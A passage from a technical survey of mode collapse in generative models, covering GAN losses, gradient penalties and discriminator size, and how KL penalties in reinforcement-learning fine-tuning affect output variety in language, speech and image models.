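When both outputs are on the same example, one must leave it to reach the other example. Leaving raises the original loss from −0.477 to −0.347, because the discriminator can reject an output in empty space with certainty, but not a duplicate that coincides with a real example. Small downhill steps therefore never reach the other example.

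*The relativistic discriminator* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2018) introduced the paired loss. The discriminator f scores a real example x and a generated output y, and the loss depends on the difference f(x) − f(y) rather than on each score alone. In the two-point case, a duplicate output can then move away from the example it covers without raising the loss, and the loss falls once that output reaches the uncovered example.

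Sun and colleagues prove that, with n real examples and n outputs, the original loss has nⁿ − n! of these traps, which is nearly 10 billion when n is 10. Most of the traps are mild, because the count includes every arrangement in which at least two outputs share an example, and a random arrangement of many outputs still covers about 63% of the examples. A generator could therefore be in a trap without having lost a whole mode.

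The paired loss has no such traps, but the proof shows only that some path leads to the right answer without the loss ever rising. Training may not follow that path. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, prove that plain gradient descent on the paired loss doesn't always converge.

### Outputs that move together

A generator's outputs also share parameters, so an update that moves one output moves others too. Durr, Mroueh and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Dynamics of Generative Adversarial Networks*, isolated this effect by replacing the generator with N points in the plane. Each point X_a moves according to the slope of the discriminator at its own position and the average slope over all the points:

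$$\frac{dX_a}{dt}=\alpha\left(\frac{g_1-g_2}{N}\,\nabla D(X_a)+g_2\,\langle\nabla D\rangle\right)$$

α is the learning rate and the angle brackets mean the average. The ratio g₂/g₁ sets how strongly the points influence one another. Durr and colleagues started 2,000 points in one cloud inside the ring of eight clusters. With g₂ = 0, each point followed its own slope, and the cloud split up and covered all eight clusters. With g₂/g₁ = 1/5, the cloud stayed together and moved from cluster to cluster indefinitely.

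With 2,000 points and that ratio, the average slope has 500 times the weight of a point's own slope. The cloud can break up only if the slopes on its two sides nearly cancel, which requires the discriminator's lowest score to be almost exactly at the centre of the cloud. A discriminator that has trained for longer can place this minimum more precisely. So the more strongly the points influenced one another, the more discriminator updates per generator update it took to prevent collapse.

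The model leaves out much of real training. It uses the same noise inputs throughout and assumes an extremely wide generator network, so the influence of one output on another never changes. But it shows that shared parameters are enough to cause cycling, even when the loss favours moving each point to a different cluster.

### Gradient penalties

Gradient penalties reduce cycling by limiting how steep the discriminator is. In the two-vowel game, charging the discriminator γv²/2 for scoring the vowels differently changes its rule to dv/dt = −u − γv. This is the equation of a damped spring. Starting at 90%, the share of "ah" changes as follows:

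| Time | No penalty | γ = 0.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 10% | 33% | 58% | 80% |
| 6 | 88% | 57% | 51% | 72% |
| 12 | 84% | 51% | 50% | 62% |

A weak penalty lets the share overshoot several times, and a strong one makes the discriminator so flat that the generator hardly moves. Durr and colleagues found the same three regimes in their particle model. A penalty of intermediate strength stopped the particles from cycling and spread them over all eight clusters.

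The two most common penalties in real GANs are R₁ and R₂. R₁ penalises the squared slope of the discriminator at real examples, and R₂ does the same at generated ones. Once the generator matches the data, the discriminator should be flat, since any remaining slope would push the generator away again. WGAN-GP, an older penalty for Wasserstein GANs, pushes the discriminator's slope towards 1. Huang and colleagues point out that this keeps the discriminator sloped even at the solution, so training doesn't converge.

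### Discriminators too small to detect missing variety

So far the discriminator has been able to tell when outputs were missing. Arora and colleagues prove that a discriminator of limited size may be unable to. If it has p parameters, then a generator that produces only about

$$m \approx \frac{p\log p}{\varepsilon^2}$$

different outputs can come within ε of the best possible value of the objective, leaving out constants and some smaller factors. To see why, draw m outputs at random from the real distribution and let the generator produce only those. For any one discriminator, the average score of the m outputs will be close to the average over the whole distribution. A network with p parameters can represent only a limited number of substantially different discriminators, so if m is large enough, the averages are close for all of them at once. More training data doesn't help, because the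 limit comes from the size of the discriminator.

The theorem is only a limited explanation of collapse. Its m outputs are a random sample of the real data, so they include every common mode. In the three-digit task, such a sample would contain nearly all 1,000 combinations, while even a small classifier could easily catch a generator that never drew a 7. The theorem therefore fits the near-duplicate faces that Arora and Zhang found with the birthday paradox test better than it fits missing digits. Even for the faces, the match is poor. For a million parameters and ε = 0.1, the formula gives over a billion outputs, far more than the roughly 160,000 different faces in two of the GANs they tested. The theorem shows that a GAN could lose variety without the discriminator detecting it, but not that training will produce such a GAN.

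Experiments suggest that discriminator size matters. When Arora and Zhang enlarged only the discriminator, the estimated number of different faces grew roughly in proportion to its size and then levelled off. Metz and colleagues found that their small GANs collapsed much less with the half-size discriminator than with the quarter-size one. In *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025) found that enlarging the discriminator improved FID more than enlarging the generator did, though we can't tell from FID how much of the gain came from greater variety.

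Larger discriminators also have a drawback, because a very flexible one can pick up accidents of the particular training images. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) proves that results on the training sample carry over to the whole distribution if the set of possible discriminators is small enough.

Arora and colleagues proposed training several generators and discriminators together. With five of each, the Inception Score on CIFAR-10 rose from 7.16 to 7.72, while a single GAN of about the same total size reached 7.34. But the Inception Score is a poor measure of variety within a class. In Arora and Zhang's test on faces, a mixture of three generators produced no more variety than a single GAN.

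### Judging several outputs at once

A discriminator that scores each image separately can't detect that a generator is repeating itself. Salimans and colleagues introduced minibatch discrimination to address this, giving the discriminator a measure of how similar each image is to the others in its batch. If generated images resemble one another more than real ones do, the discriminator can use that difference to reject them, so the generator can improve its score by varying its outputs. A simpler version supplies only the standard deviation of features across the batch. Huang and colleagues report that this version raised coverage of the three-digit combinations only from 857 to 881 in one low-capacity GAN.

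PacGAN packs several images into one input and has the discriminator decide whether the whole pack is real or generated. Packing helps most when modes are missing, because it penalises dropped modes more than uneven proportions. Suppose the real data has ten equally common modes. One generator produces eight of them equally often and drops the other two. A second keeps all ten but produces five of them 14% of the time each and the other five 6% each. If the discriminator sees one image at a time, and half the inputs are real, the best possible discriminator is right 60% of the time against either generator. If it sees pairs, it is right 68% of the time against the first and 62% against the second.

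### How much current GANs cover

Huang and colleagues combined the paired loss with both R₁ and R₂ in a GAN they call R3GAN. In a test with small networks, a generator trained with the original loss and both penalties produced 693 of the 1,000 combinations, while one trained with the paired loss and the same penalties produced them all. Training broke down early under either loss when they used R₁ alone. Using both penalties made training stable, and the pairing accounts for the extra coverage.

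They also compared a full-sized R3GAN with other GANs on this task. The last column here again converts their KL figures into an effective number of modes:

| GAN | Combinations found | Effective number (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN (an early convolutional GAN) | 99 | 33 |
| WGAN-GP | 959 | 482 |
| StyleGAN2 | 940 | 657 |
| PacGAN | 992 | 756 |
| R3GAN | 1,000 | 971 |

R3GAN has almost no room to improve on this test. In a sample of 25,600 images, even a perfectly balanced generator would have a measured effective number of only about 980 combinations, because chance makes some more common than others. The ranking of the other GANs is less informative, since Metz and colleagues went from 31 combinations to all 1,000 by changing only the network size.

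Photographs are harder. R3GAN's recall was 0.49 on a set of faces, compared with 0.43 for StyleGAN2. On small ImageNet pictures it was 0.59, slightly below the figure of about 0.63 for many diffusion models. Hyun and colleagues' GAN, which uses a similar loss, reached 0.572 on larger ImageNet pictures, compared with 0.530 for another GAN and 0.525 for a diffusion-style model that also generates in one step.

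Recall can be high even when a generator produces little variety within each mode. In *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs*, Lin, Huang and Liu (2026) trained small GANs on points spread evenly around a circle. Adding R₁ raised recall from 0.75 to 0.95, but coverage, the share of real points with a generated point close by, rose only from 0.34 to 0.37. Most generated points were still crowded into short arcs. Plots of similar tests show the same kind of crowding with R3GAN's loss.

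Their remedy, pairing regularisation, adds a network trained to identify which noise input produced each output. It can't do this when different inputs give the same output, so the generator scores better when their outputs are distinguishable. This is separate from the paired loss, which matches real examples with generated ones. The remedy raised coverage to 0.85 on the circle and from 0.64 to 0.73 on CIFAR-10, where recall stayed at 0.42. When the team also trained on altered copies of the images, a standard technique for small datasets, coverage was already 0.78 without the remedy, which added almost nothing.

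GANs for other kinds of data can still miss most modes. *Cluster Aggregated GAN (CAG)* (2025) measured what share of household appliances' operating patterns several GANs could reproduce. Earlier designs reproduced between 3% and 51%, and one that sorts the patterns into groups before training reproduced 61%. Several of the collapsed generators still did well on measures of average power. *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) still described mode collapse as the central concern with adversarial training. The image results, however, suggest that good losses and large enough networks prevent most loss of whole modes, while variety within a mode is harder to secure.

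### What carries over to a fixed score

*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* compares GAN training to an unusual kind of reinforcement learning in which the reward changes as the generator does. Most of the remedies depend on that change. Unrolling accounts for the discriminator's next updates, but a fixed score is never updated, so the second term of the gradient is zero. The paired loss also stops helping, because if f never changes, averaging the loss over real examples x gives another fixed score for each output y, and the same output is always best. A gradient penalty applied while training a learned score could make it smoother, but the score would still have a highest point.

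Developers can also retrain a reward model on the generator's latest outputs, so the score changes during training. Retraining can correct the reward model's mistakes, but it doesn't penalise repetition across outputs if people rate one output at a time.

Judging several outputs together does carry over to human ratings. Listeners who rate four sounds from a generator as a set can give the set a lower rating if all four are the same. The objective is then no longer a sum of separate ratings, so a generator that makes only its best sound will not necessarily get the highest total.

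Longer training can also reduce mode collapse in a GAN but worsen it when the score is fixed. Between 40 and 60 passes through the training data, the recall of Hyun and colleagues' GAN rose from 0.527 to 0.572, while its precision fell slightly, from 0.805 to 0.796. In the example of the three voices, where the ratings were fixed, training beyond t = 10 only made the husky voice rarer.

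## What a penalty for leaving the starting model can prevent

When the score is fixed, developers often add a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the pretrained generator that tuning starts from. The reference model normally produces varied outputs, so a generator that stays close to it should keep much of that variety. But small differences in score can easily outweigh the penalty.

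### The objective and its target

Let π_ref(x) be the probability that the reference model produces output x. With the penalty, training maximises

$$J=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_G}[D(x)]-\beta\,KL(p_G\|\pi_{ref})$$

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, and β = 0 gives the plain average score. The penalty uses reverse KL. Writing the objective out and collecting terms gives

$$J=-\beta\sum_x p_G(x)\log\frac{p_G(x)}{\pi_{ref}(x)\,e^{D(x)/\beta}}$$

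The denominator doesn't sum to one over all outputs, but dividing it by its total, Z, turns it into a distribution:

$$p_\beta(x)=\frac{\pi_{ref}(x)\,e^{D(x)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad J=\beta\log Z-\beta\,KL(p_G\|p_\beta)$$

Z doesn't depend on the generator, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, so the objective has a single optimum, p_G = p_β. Dymetman concludes that training with this penalty is a form of distribution matching, as do GX-Chen and colleagues. The variety at the optimum therefore depends on how spread out p_β is.

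This is the formula for the natural-gradient path with t = 1/β. For the three voices, the target is therefore mostly a mix of warm and husky at β = 0.1, and 99% warm at β = 0.01.

The penalty for complete collapse is finite. For a generator that makes only output x, it is β log(1/π_ref(x)). The reference model uses the warm voice in 20% of its outputs, so at β = 0.01 the penalty for a generator that uses only the warm voice is 0.016. That generator's objective is 0.9339, compared with 0.9340 for the target and 0.76 for the reference model.

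The penalty is much better at keeping a generator away from outputs that are extremely unlikely under the starting model. Suppose a faulty learned score gives a perfect 1 to a garbled sound that has a starting probability of one in a billion. At β = 0.01, making only that sound would incur a penalty of 0.21, reducing the objective to 0.79. The generator would achieve a higher objective by making the warm voice.

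### Comparing two outputs

Z cancels when we compare two outputs under the target:

$$\log\frac{p_\beta(x_1)}{p_\beta(x_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{ref}(x_1)}{\pi_{ref}(x_2)}+\frac{D(x_1)-D(x_2)}{\beta}$$

Suppose two outputs start with equal probability and their scores differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the target distribution makes the higher-scoring output e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43, times as likely as the other. If the scores come from a Bradley–Terry reward model, a gap of 0.1 means judges prefer the higher-scoring output only 52.5% of the time. At β = 1, the ratio would equal the judges' odds, about 1.1 to 1.

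Only the gap divided by β matters, so the same β can give a strong penalty with one reward model and a weak one with another whose scores are more widely spread.

When the starting probabilities differ, the penalty can favour the worse output. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one good output scores 0.75 and another scores 1, but the first starts about 6.7 times as likely. Their log-probabilities are −4.05 and −5.95, so the two are equally likely in the target when β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The formula gives these ratios:

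| β | Favoured output | Ratio to the other output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Lower-scoring | 4.1 |
| 0.15 | Lower-scoring | 1.3 |
| 0.13 | Neither | About 1 |
| 0.10 | Higher-scoring | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | Higher-scoring | About 10^10 |

The trained model's preference did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. Tuning β to this point is not a general remedy, because a training run normally uses one β for all its prompts, and a value that balances one pair of outputs can leave another pair far apart. (MARA, the method that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, changes the scores instead.)

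If two outputs have equal scores, the last term of the formula is zero, and the ratio of their probabilities keeps its starting value at every β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure when the ratio is lopsided, because they call a distribution multimodal only if all its high-scoring outputs have high probability. But if mode collapse means losing variety that the starting model had, this target has not collapsed. For example, two correct methods with a 95–5 split have 1.22 effective modes both before training and in the target.

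For right-or-wrong scores, the penalty helps in principle. Dymetman shows that as the penalty's weight β approaches zero, the penalised target approaches the filtered model, which keeps the starting model's variety among correct answers.

A weak penalty may not keep a real model at that target. GX-Chen and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter language model for a random choice of 1 or 2, and gave every correctly formatted answer a score of 1. With β between 0.001 and 0.03, all but one run ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, the more common answer from the starting model. At the optimum, every run would have kept the starting ratio of 1s to 2s, although they present the result as support for their analysis. The collapse more likely came from sampling drift and the advantage that common answers have in softmax training, which the penalty counters only weakly. If the starting split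 were 60–40, the penalty for giving only 1s would be just 0.005 at β = 0.01.

### Why a positive probability is not enough

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, argue that a KL penalty does prevent mode collapse. They train one language model to write subtly wrong steps in maths solutions and another to catch them. They derive the same target and point out that e^{D(x)/β} is never zero, so every output the reference model could produce keeps a positive probability. They conclude that the generator cannot collapse to a distribution that covers only one or a few outputs.

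The premise is right, but a positive probability can be too small to matter. If one output is 2.7 × 10^43 times as likely as another, a generator that had made a billion outputs a second since the Big Bang would almost certainly never have made the less likely one. Even without a penalty, language models give nearly every text some probability, so a positive probability doesn't show whether a model is varied or collapsed.

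Juneja and colleagues' settings allow strong concentration. They use a coefficient of 0.01 for both the penalty and an entropy bonus. GX-Chen and colleagues' derivation for this combination gives a target proportional to √π_ref(x) · e^{D(x)/0.02}. The generator scores 1 if a wrong step fools the checker and 0 if the checker catches it, so D(x) is the probability that the step fools the checker. If two wrong steps start equally likely, and one fools the checker 90% of the time and the other 80%, the target against that checker makes the first step e^5, or about 148, times as likely as the second.

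The checker keeps training, so it may learn to catch the favoured step, much as a GAN's discriminator would. In that case, the changing score, rather than the penalty, would protect variety. Juneja and colleagues remark that the target concentrates on the best outputs as the penalty's coefficient approaches zero.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a general version for groups of similar answers, which they call strategies. The highest-scoring strategy's share approaches 100% as its score lead grows relative to β, even if the reference model gives every strategy some probability. With a KL penalty, a strategy that starts at 10% takes at least 99% once it leads all the others by 6.8β, which is 0.068 when β = 0.01. The theorem also covers penalties based on the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence.

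### When the direction of KL matters

Many researchers blame collapse on the direction of the KL divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), for instance, attributes it to the mode-seeking behaviour of reverse KL and calls forward KL ideal but too hard to compute exactly.

This explanation fails for a generator flexible enough to match its target, because its optimum is the same in either direction. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this with a model that had a separate adjustable probability for each outcome, and with either direction it came close to a target with more than one peak. If the target is 99% warm voice, such a model will produce the warm voice 99% of the time with either direction.

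*TMPO* uses Pinsker's inequality to support a guarantee of variety, and claims that reverse KL cannot offer this guarantee. The inequality limits the difference between any mode's share and its target share to the square root of half the KL divergence. A divergence of 0.02, for example, keeps every share within 10 percentage points of its target. But the inequality holds for both directions of KL, so it gives no reason to prefer forward KL.

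Dymetman argues that real models usually cannot match the target, in which case direction does matter. Suppose a language model writes half its database queries in a plain style and half in a compact style. Plain queries are correct 60% of the time and compact ones 55%. Correct queries score 1, incorrect ones score 0, and β is 0.01.

A flexible model can remove the wrong answers one by one, which leaves a 52–48 split between the styles. A more limited model might be able to choose its style but have no way to tell which answers within a style will be right. The best it can do under each objective is as follows:

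| Training objective | Flexible model (plain / compact) | Model that can only choose a style |
|---|---|---|
| Average score minus a reverse-KL penalty | 52% / 48% | 99% / 1% |
| Average score minus a forward-KL penalty | 52% / 48% | 91% / 9% |
| Forward KL to the target p_β | 52% / 48% | 52% / 48% |

For the limited model, the difference in accuracy acts as a score gap of 0.05 between whole styles, which multiplies the odds against the compact style by e^{0.05/0.01}, or about 148. The model almost stops using the compact style, even though that style is right almost as often.

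Language models probably fall between these two extremes. To match the target exactly, a model would have to estimate, at each word, how likely the reference model is to finish correctly from there. This probability is easy to estimate when the task is to follow a formatting rule, but hard when it is to complete a difficult proof.

Dymetman gives another example in which three of five possible outputs are valid. One candidate model is valid 93% of the time and keeps the valid outputs in their original proportions. Another is valid 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one output. When β is below about 0.064, the second candidate scores higher on the penalised objective, even though it has only 1.5 effective modes among valid outputs, compared with 2.9 for the first. A flexible model could avoid this trade-off by being fully valid while keeping the original proportions.

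### What a forward-KL penalty does

The last two rows of the table of styles differ because adding a forward-KL penalty to the average score is not the same as minimising forward KL to p_β. With the forward penalty, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_G}[D(x)]-\beta\,KL(\pi_{ref}\|p_G)$$

At the optimum, a small increase in any output's probability must bring the same gain, Λ. This gives D(x) + βπ_ref(x)/p_G(x) = Λ, and therefore

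$$p_{fwd}(x)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{ref}(x)}{\Lambda-D(x)}$$

Λ is a number above the highest score, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Outputs with equal scores again keep their starting ratio. Suppose the reference model makes only two outputs, half the time each, and their scores differ by 0.1. The two penalties then give these ratios of the better output to the worse one:

| β | Reverse-KL penalty | Forward-KL penalty |
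|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10^43 | 200 |

At low strengths, the forward penalty is far less extreme, but a ratio of 200 still cuts an output's probability from 50% to 0.5%. The penalty also preserves some probability for bad outputs. If scores run from 0 to 1, every output keeps at least β/(1 + β) of its starting probability, which is about 9% at β = 0.1.

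GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that this objective does not have the gradient of a forward KL divergence to any fixed target, except in trivial cases such as a constant score. Minimising forward KL to a fixed target amounts to training on examples drawn from it. The gradient of the penalised objective instead corresponds to training on examples weighted by

$$\beta\,\pi_{ref}(x)+p_G(x)\,D(x)$$

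The second term depends on what the generator currently produces, and it dominates when β is small. So a generator that has almost stopped producing the husky voice trains mostly on its own warm voices.

### Experiments on the choice of divergence

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, present evidence that the direction of the KL penalty matters in practice. They built a model that answered database questions in five styles. After training with a reverse-KL penalty, it gave most answers in one style, while training with forward KL preserved the variety much better.

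They also trained Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, on a set of database questions called Bird. They tested it on held-out Bird questions, on another set of database questions called Spider, and on maths. The table gives the percentage of questions with at least one correct answer. The maths column averages six tests that allowed between 8 and 64 attempts.

| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Maths, 8–64 attempts |
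|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| No penalty | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

Forward and reverse KL did almost equally well on Bird, but forward KL did better on Spider and maths, which were not part of the training. With 16 attempts, reverse KL did better than no penalty on Bird and Spider and worse on maths, although Li and colleagues claim that it speeds up the loss of variety.

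The two runs also differ in where the penalty applies. The reverse-KL run applied both the score and the penalty to every training question. For the forward-KL run, Li and colleagues separated out the questions that the starting model got right at least six times in eight. They trained on these questions using only the starting model's correct answers, with no score, and used the score with no penalty on the rest. The first group therefore had a fixed target, so GX-Chen and colleagues' objection to forward-KL penalties does not apply to it.

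Li and colleagues provide better evidence about direction. They tested divergences that lie between reverse and forward KL, applying each to the same mastered questions with the same weight. As the divergence moved from near reverse KL to forward KL, success within 16 attempts rose from 69.1% to 71.6% on Bird and from 80.1% to 85.7% on Spider.

How much of the data the penalty covered also had a large effect. When Li and colleagues used both the score and a JS penalty on every question, success within 16 attempts on Bird reached 76.6%, above the starting model's 75.0%. But success on a single attempt fell to 57.4%, slightly below GRPO without a penalty.

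The ratio formula describes the optimum for a prompt used in training, so these results do not contradict it. It does not apply to Spider or maths, where performance changed only because the model uses the same parameters for every task. Success within 16 attempts depends on accuracy as well as variety, so only the test with five styles measures modes directly. It is also uncertain whether Li and colleagues' reverse-KL run really used reverse KL. The run follows the standard GRPO implementation, which GX-Chen and colleagues note may have estimated forward KL by accident.

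Other comparisons disagree about which direction works better. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL gave better results on maths, probably because forward KL kept the model's answers more random than was useful. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found a clear advantage for forward KL, but its penalty pulled the model towards a modified version of the current model rather than the starting model. Huang, Xu and Li trained two models with KL and JS penalties and compared their accuracy on four tests. The JS penalty gave higher accuracy in three of the eight comparisons and lower accuracy in five, and training with either penalty could end in a sudden loss of accuracy.

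## Loss of variety measured in speech, image and text models

Researchers have measured losses of variety in working speech, image and text generators, and the causes differ. Maximising even an accurate score narrows the output, as it did with the three voices. A score can also be too narrow from the start, because raters favour the familiar or because an average hides their different tastes. Or it can leave out a quality, such as the melody of speech, so that nothing in training preserves it. Improving the score would help where it is narrow or incomplete, but not with the narrowing that comes from maximising it.

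### Speech trained on transcription accuracy

Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, built a Korean text-to-speech model for call centres. They trained an existing model with 1 billion parameters on 36,000 hours of Korean speech, then on 18 hours from one speaker. Next they applied GRPO with 1.6 million text prompts. The score combined the error rate of an automatic transcript with a likelihood term, and neither measured prosody (the pitch movement, rhythm and phrasing of speech).

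Shin and colleagues tested the results by having 27 listeners cast 596 votes on which of two recordings had more natural pitch and flow. They turned the votes into Elo ratings, a type of score from chess, where a 400-point lead usually means 10-to-1 odds of winning a comparison.

| Model | Character error rate | Listener rating (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.90% | 1150 |
| GRPO on transcription | 2.20% | 754 |
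| GRPO on transcription and speaker similarity | 42.63% | 879 |
| Preference pairs, round 1 | 5.80% | 1097 |
| Preference pairs, round 2 | 3.60% | 1190 |
| Preference pairs, round 3 | 3.30% | 1064 |

Training a speech model on transcription cut errors by about a quarter but flattened its pitch towards a monotone. The starting model led the trained one by 396 points, which means that listeners would choose it about 91% of the time. Rewarding similarity to the target speaker did not solve the problem, because the model often failed to stop at the end of an utterance.

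The last three rows come from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of outputs without a separate reward model. Each round used 200 new pairs judged by people and continued from the previous round's model. Round 1 began from the starting model, and the rating fell from 1150 to 1097. Shin and colleagues describe this as a rise, which is true only in comparison with the GRPO model. Only round 2 finished above the starting model, and its 40-point lead corresponds to being preferred in about 56% of comparisons. With roughly 130 votes per system, each rating has a sampling error of about 30 points, so that lead could easily be chance and is weak evidence that the preference pairs improved on the original. The experiment does provide good evidence that the transcription score damaged prosody.

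Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in Chinese role-play speech (*Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability*). They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on television drama, then trained it with GRPO on different scores. Their style score measures how well a generated reading helps another model predict the actor's real recording of the same line. In the final test, 48 annotators rated how well the speech suited the character and scene, from 0.5 to 5.

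| Score used in GRPO | Character error rate | Listener rating |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 3.3% | 3.18 |
| Accuracy only | 0.8% | 2.33 |
| Style only | 61.1% | 1.15 |
| Accuracy and style | 1.1% | 3.58 |

Training on accuracy alone again produced flatter speech that listeners liked less. Training on style alone produced mostly unintelligible speech, with repeated sounds at the ends of utterances. Training on both scores together improved both accuracy and style. But the style score compares every reading with one actor's performance, so maximising it would pull all readings of a line towards that performance, even if other readings suited the scene equally well.

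Flat speech is not quite the same as mode collapse, because a model could read every sentence with lively pitch and still read it the same way each time. These two experiments mainly measured whether individual recordings were expressive, not how many good readings of one sentence the model could produce.

### Why an unmeasured quality shrinks

Omitting a quality from the score does not by itself reduce variation in that quality. If lively and flat readings scored exactly the same, only sampling drift or the initial advantage of the more common kind could favour one over the other.

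In practice the scores are probably not quite equal. If a recogniser gets 98% of characters right in flat readings and 97% in lively ones, and the model starts with equal numbers of each, then on the natural-gradient path flat readings outnumber lively ones by about 148 to 1 at t = 500. A developer might never notice a one-point difference in transcription accuracy, but it would remove nearly all the lively readings.

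Training a speech model on a score can change qualities that the score doesn't measure, such as speaking rate. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* that models trained on recognition accuracy tend to speak more slowly, because slower speech is easier to transcribe.

### Variety terms in newer speech systems

Gao and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, added terms for both problems to the score of a 0.5-billion-parameter speech model. For each text the model produces a group of G recordings, and recording i earns

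$$\frac{1}{G\,L_i}\sum_{k=1}^{G} d(s_i,s_k)+\sigma_i$$

Here s_i is recording i as a sequence of sound tokens, L_i is its length, and d counts the edits needed to turn one sequence into another. σ_i is the standard deviation of the recording's normalised pitch. The first term compares recordings with one another, so repetition lowers it. The pitch term is calculated for each recording separately, so a model could maximise it by repeating one reading with highly varied pitch.

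To stop the speech from slowing down, a separate term penalises recordings whose length differs from the group's median. It penalises fast readings as well as slow ones, so it removes some variety in speaking rate.

Accuracy and duration terms together lowered the Chinese word error rate from 4.28% to 3.33%. Adding the variety terms raised it slightly, to 3.41%, and raised the English rate from 5.28% to 5.58%. Gao and colleagues report that the version with variety terms did best in listening tests but give no figures for those tests, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

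*Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (Xiang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system from July 2026 with a similar design. It combines terms for content, duration, variety and prosody, where the prosody term rewards plausible pauses and timing. The first phase of reinforcement learning leaves out some material, including dialects and detailed style instructions, because the basic score does not measure whether the model gets those right. A later phase adds dialect samples and a score for correct dialect. This is a sensible precaution, although training on standard speech could still alter the dialects through shared parameters. The system led a public listening leaderboard that month, but so many of its parts were new that its position can't be credited to the variety term.

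### Images trained on preference scores

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured variety before and after GRPO in two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. It used two learned scores, PickScore and HPSv2, both trained on people's preferences between images. One of its measures, the Vendi Score, is the effective number of distinct images, calculated from the similarities between them. For n images, the score ranges from 1 if they are all identical to n if they have nothing in common.

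| Generator and training score | Vendi Score before | After GRPO | After GRPO with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore | 79.0 | 36.9 | 43.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2 | 79.0 | 40.8 | 44.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 72.7 | 36.2 | 39.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv2 | 72.7 | 33.8 | 35.7 |

Variety fell by about half in every case. The KL penalty prevented only 5% to 16% of that loss, which fits the earlier argument that small differences in score can outweigh a weak penalty. A stronger penalty might have preserved more variety but lowered the score somewhat.

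Both scores rate one image at a time, and *DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss of variety to this. But a preference score can also be biased towards one look, and this experiment does not separate the two causes.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, attribute most of the loss of variety to the score. They tested FLUX.1-dev, another image generator, after training with DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, two adaptations of GRPO to images. The training score was HPS-v2.1, a later version of HPSv2. Their test has 3,200 prompts that explicitly ask for different faces, artistic styles, layouts, lighting and colours.

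| Measure | FLUX.1-dev | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS-v2.1, the training score | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.367 |
| Coverage of artistic styles | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 |
| Spread of layouts | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 |
| Variation in light and colour | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 |
| Sameness of faces (lower is more varied) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 |
| Accuracy in following prompts (GenEval) | 0.663 | 0.522 | 0.517 |

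Flow-GRPO reached the highest score but lost three quarters of its style coverage. Chen and colleagues trace this loss to HPS-v2.1, which gives higher scores to smooth, glossy images. In one example, the generator was prompted for minimalism but produced an oily, over-rendered picture, which received a low rating from a person and a high learned score.

They then corrected the score for this bias and retrained the generator. Style coverage rose to 0.253, above the starting model's 0.179, while HPS-v2.1 still improved to 0.343. This supports their explanation, because narrowing caused only by maximisation should have remained. However, the corrected run's HPS-v2.1 was well below Flow-GRPO's 0.367, so milder optimisation may account for some of the difference in coverage.

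This test measures something different from the Vendi comparison. It does not sample several images from the same prompt, so a generator could pass by drawing one perfect image for each of the 3,200 prompts.

### Why entropy can miss the loss in image models

Developers of language models often watch entropy during training for signs of collapse. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, show that the usual version of this check can't work for image generators trained with Flow-GRPO. At each step of generation, the sampler adds Gaussian noise of a preset size around a point that the network chooses. Training can move the point but can't change the amount of noise, and a Gaussian's entropy depends only on its spread, so the entropy at each step stays constant throughout training.

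The entropy of each step therefore stays constant even if every run ends in the same face. Tan and colleagues confirmed that the entropy stayed level during training while the variance of the images fell, both in their pixels and in the features that the learned score uses. An entropy bonus on the steps would have no effect, since the gradient of a constant is zero. Measures of variety have to compare the finished images or their features.

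### Repetition in text models

Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that RLHF made a language model's answers less varied than supervised fine-tuning did. More recent work has tested many finished models on the kinds of request people make.

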